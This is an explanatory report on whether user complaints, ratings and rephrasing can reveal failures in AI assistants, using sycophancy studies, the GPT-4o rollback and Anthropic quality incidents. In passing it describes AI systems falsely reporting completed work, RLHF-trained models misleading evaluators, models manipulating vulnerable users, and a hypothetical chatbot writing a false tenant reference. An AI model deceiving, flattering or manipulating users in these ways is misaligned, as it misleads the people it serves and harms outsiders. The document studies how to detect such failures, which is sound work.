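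If expertise affects who objects, complaint rates can mislead a developer who compares groups of users. Suppose the refund assistant gives the wrong limit equally often to regular customers, who know the shop's rules, and to first-time buyers, who don't. The regulars will complain more, and the shop may conclude it serves first-time buyers better.

Users also respond differently when more is at stake. Shao and colleagues sorted tasks into four levels, from private and easily reversed to irreversible or with serious public, financial or legal consequences. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns at the lowest level and 12.4 at the highest, so length partly reflects the importance of the task. This is another reason not to treat a long conversation as a failed one. Between the third level and the highest, the share of conversations in which users mainly sought explanations rose from 11% to 21%, while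 the share in which they mainly reworked Claude's output fell from 60% to 52%. A monitor that detects only objections could miss a worried user who asks Claude to explain a contract clause again.

How polished an answer looks may also affect whether users react to its failures. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* tracks habits of skilled use in nearly 10,000 anonymised conversations. The Decoder reports that users were less likely to check for errors when Claude's output looked polished. Users told Claude how to work with them, for instance by asking it to challenge mistaken assumptions, in only 30% of the conversations. However, transcripts don't capture all the checking that people do. Someone who receives a finished report may find a mistake later and correct it in a word processor without telling Claude.

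## Failures that users do not see or that they like

An expert may catch a misapplied accounting rule that a novice misses. Expertise helps less when a model misreports something it did out of the user's sight, or when the user is pleased with a bad answer. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether users notice failures that are hidden from them, failures they enjoy, and failures that hurt someone outside the conversation.

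### A deception that succeeds completely

Suppose the kettle customer asks the shop's assistant to register her two-year warranty. The registration system returns an error, but the assistant replies, "Done, your kettle is registered." Another customer makes the same request, her registration goes through, and she gets the same reply. Both say thanks and close the window. Both believe their kettles are registered, so whether the confirmation was true can't affect what they do next.

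Any trace is then equally common after true and false confirmations. In the terms of the earlier formula, sensitivity s equals the false-alarm rate 1 − c, and the formula reduces to

positive predictive value = s·b / (s·b + s·(1 − b)) = b.

If 1% of confirmations are false, 1% of the flagged ones will be false too, so a reviewer would do just as well opening conversations at random. The shop has to check its registration records, because a better classifier or a larger log would not help.

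The customer never finds out that she was deceived if the kettle lasts two years, but she complains if it breaks after 18 months and the shop refuses her claim. Traces can reveal a deception only if the user discovers it, as programmers did when they ran the code and caught false reports of finished work. OpenAI, by contrast, found calculator hacking by examining the replies themselves.

Acting on complaints can also leave the better-hidden deceptions in place. Suppose the assistant falsely confirms 100 warranties a month, and 40 customers notice because an expected email never arrives. If the shop fixes only the fault behind those 40, complaints drop to zero, but 60 customers a month still have no warranty.

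### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

Training might also make a model's errors more convincing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that get high scores from a reward model, which is based on people's judgements. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small models before and after RLHF. Thirty-five paid evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

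Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. In one version of the story task, evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. If users complained about every wrong answer they rejected, complaints about wrong answers would fall by two-fifths, and the model would look much improved.

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* later reported serious faults in the training. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model was never given the story. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only judge whether an argument sounded right. Training a newer model with these faults fixed raised accuracy from 49%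 to 72%.

The check covered only one of the two versions of the story task and did not repeat the tests with people. With the faults restored and the newer model still in use, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. Wen and colleagues told the reviewers that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

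The trained models fooled people paid to check, but the experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models. ICLR Blogposts still accepts the general risk and notes that training on users' feedback has already caused the problem in a released product.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. If 80% of ordinary ratings are positive and the manipulated 2% always press thumbs-up, the overall share of positive ratings rises to 80.4%, which the developer would see as a slight improvement. Simulated users may be easier to exploit than real ones, but an average would hide the manipulation of either.

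### When the user likes the failure

Suppose the customer who gave her kettle to her sister learns that the shop would have refunded it. She demands that her sister pay her the price of the kettle. Her sister refuses, and the customer asks two chatbots who is right. The first tells her that she is completely right and that her sister is taking advantage of her. The second points out that the kettle was a gift. She gives the first a thumbs-up and returns to it after the next quarrel.

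A sycophantic chatbot agrees with or flatters users more than the facts justify. Thumbs-down ratings can make this behaviour harder to find. Suppose 5% of rated conversations contain sycophancy, and users give a thumbs-down to 15% of those but to 20% of the rest. Only 3.8% of the thumbs-down conversations then contain sycophancy, so a reviewer would find more of it by sampling rated conversations at random.

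### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a failure in GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. OpenAI released an update to the model over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to the use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal, a score that training tries to raise, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This assessment does not prove that the ratings caused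 the failure.

Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which compare how different users respond to different versions of a product. The measures included ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use. The small group who tried the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's own evaluations generally looked good too. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, though they did not explicitly name sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease.

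OpenAI watched early usage, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

User feedback therefore helped both to cause the failure and to expose it. The episode shows that a small test group can rate a model favourably even when it has a fault serious enough to justify withdrawing it. OpenAI does not say which signals were decisive on Sunday, so we can't conclude that ratings alone would have caught the fault.

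OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its evaluations and A/B tests, and let some users volunteer to try models early. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

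### How strongly people prefer agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 Reddit disputes where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then measured the effects. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable, according to the study's earlier preprint,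 Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025).

| Estimated effect of sycophancy, in points on a seven-point scale | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
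| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more. In the preprint, people described the sycophantic and critical models as objective about equally often. Many apparently liked the flattery without recognising it, so the same failure may be both hidden and enjoyable.

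The experiments compared flattery only with replies that condemned the participant, and people may simply have disliked being condemned. Cheng and colleagues say they left out neutral replies because participants often read them as agreement.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

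The preference for agreement therefore still appears in a fairer comparison, although nearly half of the participants chose something else. The effect on judgement is less certain. In a separate test with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more than a conversation with a neutral one. The critical replies may have caused some of the difference Cheng and colleagues measured, by making people more willing to apologise.

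### How Claude's users rated disempowering conversations

*Who's in Charge?* looked for related failures in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows whether any of this has happened, so the study mainly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead to it. The rates of severe disempowerment potential below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

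| Kind of potential | What a severe case looks like | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

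Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Claude most often risked distorting a user's view of reality by validating what the user already believed, and less often by making things up. Users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, and seldom pushed back.

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard, since two people choosing levels at random would meet it 62.5% of the time. The rates are therefore best read as rough estimates.

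The researchers applied the same classifiers to 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025. Users had given 79.8% of them a thumbs-up. The share was higher among interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this was true of all three kinds. The pattern held across subjects, so a tendency to rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones does not fully explain it.

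Ratings fell below average when the conversation showed that a user had acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that was not their own. This partly reflects how such cases were identified, since the signs often include expressions of regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them gave above-average ratings. A monitor based on thumbs-down ratings would therefore be least effective when the user remained deceived.

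The ratings don't show that users preferred the distortion itself. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, and a conversation with disempowerment potential may also have been useful. A preference in the ratings also may not carry over fully into training. When the researchers used one of Anthropic's standard preference models to choose among Claude's replies to 360 invented conversations, the frequency of disempowering replies changed little.

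### When the harm falls on someone else

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to write a reference for a former tenant. He admits that she always paid on time but wants the letter to say that she didn't, because she once reported him for damp. The chatbot writes a convincing letter, the landlord gives it a thumbs-up, and the tenant is turned down for her next flat.

Like the customer who took her neighbour's refund, the landlord has no reason to object to what he saw. The tenant does, but she was not part of the conversation and may never learn that a chatbot wrote the letter. Surveying users more often or reading their reactions more closely would not reveal the problem, because the landlord would only give more praise.

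The evidence on people outside the chat is indirect. *Who's in Charge?* found that their thoughts and motives were the most common subject of reality distortion potential. In some groups of conversations, Claude called users' partners "manipulative" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Claude might have been right about some of these partners, but it had heard only one side, and the partners could not correct it.

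Cheng and colleagues had participants write to the other person in a dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. A missing apology leaves the recipient worse off, even though they never used the model. The 11 models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions on which they took a clear position. One example was a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work. These were test prompts, so the figure measures how often the models approved such actions, not how often anyone was harmed.

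The landlord's conversation would probably not have appeared in the disempowerment figures, because the researchers excluded users who showed malicious intent. They did not want Claude to empower such users. That makes sense for a study of users' autonomy, but it leaves out conversations in which the user and the model harm someone else together. A complaints form open to the public would let outsiders object, provided they knew that a model was involved.

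### Waiting for regret

Some failures that users miss or enjoy at first leave a trace later. The warranty customer complains when her claim fails, and the woman who quarrelled with her sister may come to regret sending the message.

*Who's in Charge?* found such traces in Claude conversations. In one group of about 50 conversations, users had sent partners, relatives or love interests messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These comments are far more specific than a thumbs-down because they identify both the advice and its result.

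Signs that a user had acted on distorted guidance are also scarce. They appeared in 0.018% of all conversations, while about 0.9% had moderate or severe potential for such action, a ratio of roughly one to 50. This ratio does not measure sensitivity, because most of the other at-risk conversations may have done no harm. However, the study could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it. A developer could also search later conversations if it kept them long enough and linked them to the same person. But Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited period, and harm can appear much later, such as when a warranty claim fails after 18 months.

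Users also have to discover a problem before they can regret it. Most people who had come to believe conspiracy theories or other falsehoods continued to express belief in them. Some had lost money or damaged relationships, yet their later traces looked like those of satisfied users.

### Asking users afterwards

Surveys can reach users who don't come back to complain. In the best test of this approach, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or to use no chatbot. They surveyed the chatbot users after each session, each week and at the end.

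In session surveys throughout the three weeks, people with the sycophantic chatbot found it more helpful and felt better after talking to it than people with the other chatbots did. They also felt increasingly understood by it. But they reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people.

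A survey that asked users only about the chatbot would have drawn praise even after three weeks, but asking about their lives revealed a possible downside. The downside was visible only against a comparison group, because 5.51 out of 7 looks healthy by itself. The difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. A company could run the same kind of experiment by giving randomly chosen users different versions of a model and surveying them weeks later.

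Even a well-designed survey can't reveal a deception that the user still believes. The warranty customer would report that her kettle was registered, and the landlord would recommend the chatbot to other landlords.

### Treating praise as a warning

If people reward flattery, a developer might look for failures among the conversations users liked most. The classifier instructions in *Who's in Charge?* use a version of this idea, listing gratitude out of proportion to the help given and a lack of pushback over several exchanges among the signs that a conversation needs a closer look. But these are two of many criteria, so the study's results can't show how well praise alone would detect failures.

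Ordinary thumbs-up ratings would be a poor way to detect flattery, because most praise from users is deserved. With the invented figures from the quarrelling sisters' example, flattery would make up 5.3% of thumbs-up conversations and 5% of all rated ones, so checking thumbs-up conversations would be hardly better than checking rated ones at random.

A sudden rise in praise is just as ambiguous. The share of positive ratings for Claude grew from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, while the share of rated interactions with disempowerment potential also grew. The first trend could be due to better models, and either could be due to changes in who gives ratings.

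Praise is more useful as a warning when other evidence contradicts it, as the testers' unease did before the GPT-4o release.

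## Whether a rise in traces gives early warning

The fourth premise is that traces appear early enough to matter. Anthropic has published dated accounts of two periods, one in 2025 and one in 2026, when users complained that Claude had got worse and turned out to be right. In both, users noticed the decline before the company's own tests detected it, and weeks still passed before Anthropic had fixed everything.

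### Three faults in August and September 2025

In August 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude began to degrade some of its answers. A routing fault sent short requests to servers set up for very long ones. A stray-character fault put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious syntax errors into code. A word-selection fault sometimes excluded the most probable next word from Claude's choices. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's explanation, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). Sonnet, Opus and Haiku are Claude models of different sizes.

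| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 August | The routing fault begins, affecting about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 |
| Early August | Some users report worse answers |
| 25–26 August | The stray-character and word-selection faults begin |
| Late August | Reports become more frequent and persistent, and Anthropic opens an investigation |
| 28 August | Anthropic removes the stray-character fault from Opus 4.1 |
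| 29 August | A routine load-balancing change sends more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jump |
| 31 August | The routing fault affects 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour |
| 2 September | Anthropic removes the stray-character fault from Sonnet 4 |
| 4 September | Anthropic deploys a routing fix and removes the word-selection fault from Haiku 3.5 |
| 9 September | Anthropic publicly confirms two faults affecting Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 |
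| 12 September | Anthropic removes the word-selection fault from Opus 3 |
| 18 September | The routing fix reaches the last platform |

Users noticed the decline first. Anthropic says its evaluations did not pick up what users were describing, and that the growing number of reports prompted its investigation. Reports about Opus 3 also showed that the word-selection fault had spread beyond Haiku 3.5, where Anthropic had first seen it. In its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped to isolate the faults.

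The routing fault lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix. Most of the damage came after the load-balancing change of 29 August, so the delay probably did the most harm in the six days that followed. Anthropic acted faster on Opus 4.1. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice that the model's quality declined for 56.5 hours, but the notice does not explain how Anthropic detected the decline.

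The complaints of early August were less clearly a warning about the routing fault. Anthropic found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, on capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. Someone who complained on 7 August might therefore have encountered the routing fault, an overloaded server or an ordinary bad answer.

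### Why tests missed the faults and reports conflicted

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and engineers made spot checks. Anthropic also released changes to a small "canary" group of users first. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result can miss a fault that causes mistakes along the way.

The word-selection fault was also hard to reproduce. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for every possible next word and draws from the most probable ones. Anthropic's code found those words with a fast approximate method that sometimes returned completely wrong results on Google's TPU chips. A workaround from December 2024 hid the bug until August 2025, when Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause. The same request could then succeed once and fail the next time, and switching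 on debugging tools could change the result.

Users' reports seemed to contradict each other because they had different experiences. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the routing fault had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, and some users got one bad answer after another while others saw nothing unusual. The fault's frequency also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI.

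Some users took the faults for dishonesty. The Decoder (2025) quotes complaints that Claude had begun to "lie about the changes it made to code". A false claim about finished work is deceptive by OpenAI's working definition, but here reports of such claims surged while servers were malfunctioning. A developer therefore can't assume from a rise in accusations of lying that the model has acquired a new tendency to deceive.

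Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* explains that these controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those that nobody had reported as feedback. Engineers therefore could not just open the bad conversations and try to reproduce the fault. Unlike a thumbs-down or a bug report, a rephrased question or an early exit did not count as a complaint or give engineers anything to read.

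The most avoidable delay came after 29 August. Complaints jumped the same day as the load-balancing change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two. It had no clear way to match online complaints with its recent changes, and the load-balancing change looked routine.

### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

The second decline affected Claude Code. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, Anthropic traced it to three changes in the product and found no fault in the API, which other companies' software uses to reach Claude directly.

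| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 March | Anthropic lowers the default reasoning effort from high to medium |
| Early March | Anthropic starts to investigate complaints |
| 26 March | A bug begins to erase Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions |
| 2 April | A widely read complaint appears on GitHub, a site for sharing code |
| 7 April | Anthropic reverses the effort change |
| 10 April | Anthropic fixes the erased-reasoning bug |
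| 16 April | Anthropic tells Claude to keep its messages short |
| 20 April | Anthropic removes that instruction |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort level to medium after some users complained that Claude thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium effort made Claude slightly less intelligent but much faster, and Anthropic explained the change to users. Soon afterwards, people began to report that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added reminders that they could raise the setting, but most left it at medium. It would have been a mistake to count those users as satisfied if many of them never changed settings at all.

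The erased-reasoning bug came from an attempt to make resuming old sessions faster and cheaper for users. Anthropic meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program kept deleting it at every later turn. Claude continued working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Users described it as forgetful and repetitive, and some complained separately that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the same bug caused both problems, because each deletion also forced its servers to reprocess text they would otherwise have had in storage.

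The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and employees' use of the product. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated display change hid it in most of the sessions staff checked. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Users were the first to notice this decline too, and Anthropic credits those who used the feedback command or posted examples that others could reproduce. It doesn't mention the dashboard of swearing and frustration that it kept for Claude Code. The instruction to write short messages is a partial exception. Complaints led Anthropic to investigate, but it identified this cause by removing lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

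The effort change lasted 34 days, the bug 15 and the instruction four. For the effort change in particular, the warning came early, but Anthropic was slow to respond given that it knew what it had changed and when.

### What one user's logs showed

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed the GitHub complaint of 2 April. Several accounts, including *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026), credit her with analysing 6,852 session files. But *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) attributes the analysis to Ben Vanik. The original report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), supports this. It presents the logs as his own and states that Claude wrote the analysis. The sessions ran from 30 January to 1 April.

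| Per 1,000 actions by the agent | 30 Jan – 12 Feb | 13 Feb – 7 March | 8–23 March | 24 March – 1 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions by the user | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |
| Claude visibly reversing itself ("oh wait") | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |

The share of Vanik's prompts that showed frustration rose from 5.8% before 8 March to 9.8% afterwards. Claude read 6.6 files per edit in the earliest period but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. Vanik suggested that Anthropic could watch for similar signs across all its users to detect a decline before anyone filed a report.

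His logs make it plausible that a rise in traces gives early warning. Interruptions had already doubled before 8 March, nearly a month before the GitHub complaint, and they almost doubled again in the period when the erased-reasoning bug began. But he chose these measures after becoming convinced that Claude was worse, and he had also changed how he worked. In early March he went from running one to three sessions at once to running five to ten or more. When the results disappointed him, he went back to supervising single sessions. Someone who watches an agent closely will interrupt it more often, even if the agent makes no more mistakes.

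The dates do not fit Anthropic's explanation neatly either, because the decline in Vanik's logs began in mid-February, before any of the three changes. He blamed a reduction in Claude's reasoning, which he believed Anthropic had then hidden. Boris Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. He pointed to the effort setting and to a new model released on 9 February, which adjusts how long it reasons. The new model might explain the February figures, but Anthropic's later account does not list it as a cause. The logs are good evidence that something had changed for one demanding user, but much weaker evidence of the cause.

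### How many conversations it takes to see a rise

A company doesn't have to wait for a user like Vanik if it can detect a rise in its own totals. Suppose that 10% of conversations normally contain a rephrase. A fault then affects 0.8% of conversations, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that the routing fault affected at first, and users rephrase in 40% of those. The new overall rate is

0.992 × 10% + 0.008 × 40% = 10.24%.

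Users rephrase four times as often when they encounter the fault, but the overall rate of rephrasing has barely risen because 99.2% of conversations are unaffected.

Rates also differ from one period to the next by chance. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. With n conversations in each period and a normal rate p, it is about √(2p(1 − p)/n). If the company requires a difference of z standard errors, the fault affects a share f of conversations, and r is the rephrasing rate among them, then

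n ≈ 2z² · p(1 − p) / (f · (r − p))².

For the difference to equal five standard errors, n must be 2 × 25 × 0.09 / 0.0024², or about 780,000 conversations in each period. A service with a million conversations a day would collect that many in less than a day, but the kettle shop, with perhaps 1,000 a day, would need more than two years.

Five standard errors is a strict requirement, because chance alone produces a difference at least that large only about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Chance produces a difference of at least two standard errors in about one comparison in 22, so a company that checked 100 measures a day with its alarm set at two would get four or five false alarms daily. In practice the company might collect enough data to expect a difference of five from the fault and set its alarm at three, which would detect the fault about 98% of the time.

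The share of conversations with the fault matters most, because the formula squares it. At 16%, the share in the routing fault's worst hour, the same test needs slightly fewer than 2,000 conversations in each period. A failure in one conversation in 100,000 raises the overall rate from 10% to 10.0003%. That failure is 800 times rarer than the routing fault was at first, so the test needs 800², or 640,000, times as many conversations, about 500 billion in each period. ChatGPT received an estimated 2.6 billion messages a day in mid-2025. Even if each message had been a separate conversation, collecting enough for one period would have taken more than six months.

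The formula also somewhat underestimates the number of conversations required, because it treats them as independent. Some people rephrase habitually, and sticky routing repeatedly gave bad answers to the same users. If each user contributes m conversations and the correlation between conversations by the same user is ρ, the number required grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1, it rises from 780,000 to almost 1.5 million.

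### Why rare failures have to be found one by one

A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations is too rare to show up in the total number of traces, but each failure may leave a trace. To find these failures, the developer has to examine flagged conversations individually. A million conversations would include ten such failures. If the developer flagged every conversation in which the user rephrased a request, it would have to examine about 100,000 conversations to find four of the ten.

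Users rephrase four times as often after a failure (40%) as otherwise (10%), so a conversation flagged for rephrasing has four times the usual odds of containing a failure. One flagged conversation in 25,000 contains the failure, compared with one in 100,000 overall. A reviewer who read only flagged conversations would read three-quarters fewer for each failure found, but that is still too many to review, and the reviewer would miss the six failures after which the user did not rephrase.

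Combining several signals works better than relying on one. If two independent signals each multiply the odds that a conversation contains the failure by four, together they multiply them by sixteen. The developer would need nearly seven such signals for one flagged conversation in ten to contain the failure. Real signals overlap, because a frustrated user tends to rephrase, complain and leave, so seven would not be enough.

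What a user writes can be much stronger evidence than the fact that they wrote again. If a customer types, "You said my kettle was registered, but the manufacturer has no record of it," the shop can check that specific claim. The stray-character fault is similar. A Thai greeting almost never appears in the middle of an answer to an English speaker when the system is working, so one saved conversation is reason enough to look for a fault. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. A count of rephrases leaves out this kind of evidence, so a person or program has to read the text.

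### What else changes the rate

The calculations so far account only for random variation. With enough conversations, a company can be sure that the rate has changed but still be wrong about why.

A change in who uses the product, or what they use it for, can produce the same rise as a fault. Suppose users rephrase in 18% of coding conversations and 8% of all others, and coding makes up 20% of conversations. The overall rate is then 10%. If coding grows to 22.4% when a university term begins, the overall rate rises to 10.24%, the same rate the fault produced. Collecting more data would make the company more certain that the rate had risen, even though the model didn't cause the rise.

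New features also change how customers behave. If the shop adds a "try again" button, some customers will press it instead of typing their question a second time, so rephrasing falls even though the answers are no better. The day of the week can matter too, if people bring work problems on Monday and recipes on Saturday. A company that compares Monday with Sunday may think it sees a fault every week, and a month with five weekends can look better than a month with four.

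News can also create complaints, because people who have just read that a model is worse may complain about mistakes they would have ignored a week earlier. In August 2024 a Reddit post claimed that Claude had become much less capable, and many readers agreed. The Decoder quotes the poster as saying that Anthropic must investigate because "too many people are agreeing with me in the comments." Anthropic replied that an initial investigation had found no widespread problem and that it had not changed the model or the systems that run it (reproduced in Willison, 2024). This was probably a false alarm, though a company's first investigation can miss a fault, as Anthropic's did in 2026.

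The complaints of April 2026 had several possible causes. Laurenzo's post had by then drawn thousands of reactions and press coverage, which may have prompted some of the complaints. Fortune (2026) describes users who cancelled their subscriptions over Claude Code's performance, but it also reports a change in prices for business customers that could greatly raise costs for heavy users. A cancellation that month might have been about quality, price or both. Headlines should affect rephrasing less than they affect public posts, because people rephrase to get an answer, but a suspicious user may still interrupt the model sooner.

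*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tracked the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, measured by graders, in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI released four successive models in the GPT-5 series during that time. The median category's rate varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next, so for a typical kind of misbehaviour, a rise in the weeks after a release is weak evidence that the new model is worse. Above the 75th percentile the pattern reversed, and the largest changes were between models.

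Some of the variation within a deployment may be chance. If the sample were spread evenly over those months, it would include roughly 40,000 conversations a week, and a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 conversations would appear about four times a week. OpenAI also updated the models' system prompts while they were in use, so some of the swings may be real effects of those updates, as with Anthropic's instruction to write short messages. The finding is about what the model did, whereas traces also vary with how readily users react.

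A good part of the rise or fall in traces comes from changes in the mix of conversations. When Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had the same model answer conversations from two successive deployments, the largest difference in any category was about 2.5-fold. They say the mix changes because of world events, new tools, new uses, seasonal habits, and privacy updates that can alter whose conversations a company can study.

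### Comparing versions at the same time

The best remedy is to assign users at random to the old or the new version and compare the two groups in the same week, so that a university term, a weekend or a newspaper story affects both. If Anthropic had kept a random half of Claude Code's users on high effort in March 2026, it could have seen whether the users on medium effort interrupted and complained more, without deciding whether overall complaints were unusually high.

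A comparison detects only what differs between the groups. If the company compares two models and then changes the load balancing for both, answers may get worse in both groups and the comparison will not show it. Changes to servers and instructions therefore need their own comparisons, even when they look routine. News can also skew the results if it concerns only the new version and users know which version they have. If users like the fault, the faulty version will do better in the comparison, as happened in the A/B tests of GPT-4o.

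In a staged release, a small share of users gets a change before everyone else. After the 2026 incident, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less capable, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before reaching more users. Anthropic had already used canary groups in 2025 without catching the three faults, so a staged release helps only if the company measures something the fault affects before the change goes further.

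Detecting a fault also takes longer in a small stage. Take the fault that raises rephrasing from 10% to 10.24%, on a service with a million conversations a day. With 1% of traffic on the new version, the company would wait about 39 days for a difference of five standard errors, which is longer than the routing fault went unfixed. With 10%, it would wait a little over four days. The new version would handle roughly 400,000 conversations in either case, so the smaller stage hardly reduces how many people meet the fault before it is detected. It does reduce how many meet the fault while engineers look for the cause, or while the company waits for traces that take weeks to appear, such as refund disputes.

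Breaking the figures down by version, hardware and task can save far more time. If the log records which kind of server answered each request, a company can compare short requests on the wrong servers with short requests on the right ones. The rates would be 40% and 10%, and about 90 conversations from each group would give a difference of five standard errors. Detecting the same fault from the overall rate took 780,000 conversations per period. Breaking the rate down by task also shows the effect of the university term, because the rate would stay at 18% for coding and 8% for everything else.

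A company that does this will make many comparisons. Ten versions, three kinds of hardware and 20 types of task give 600 groups, and an alarm set at two standard errors would go off for about 27 of them by chance. At five standard errors, false alarms would almost disappear and the company could still detect a fault concentrated in one group, but a fault spread thinly across all of them would remain hard to detect.

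Vanik's logs are in effect usage traces broken down to a single user. The report lists 7,348 of his prompts before 8 March and 3,975 afterwards. If the frustration rates apply to those prompts and each prompt were independent, the rise from 5.8% to 9.8% would be about seven standard errors. One heavy user was enough to show the rise because the decline affected most of what he did. But the calculation can't distinguish a worse model from a change in his working habits. A company that searches thousands of heavy users for a decline will also find some whose results worsened by chance.

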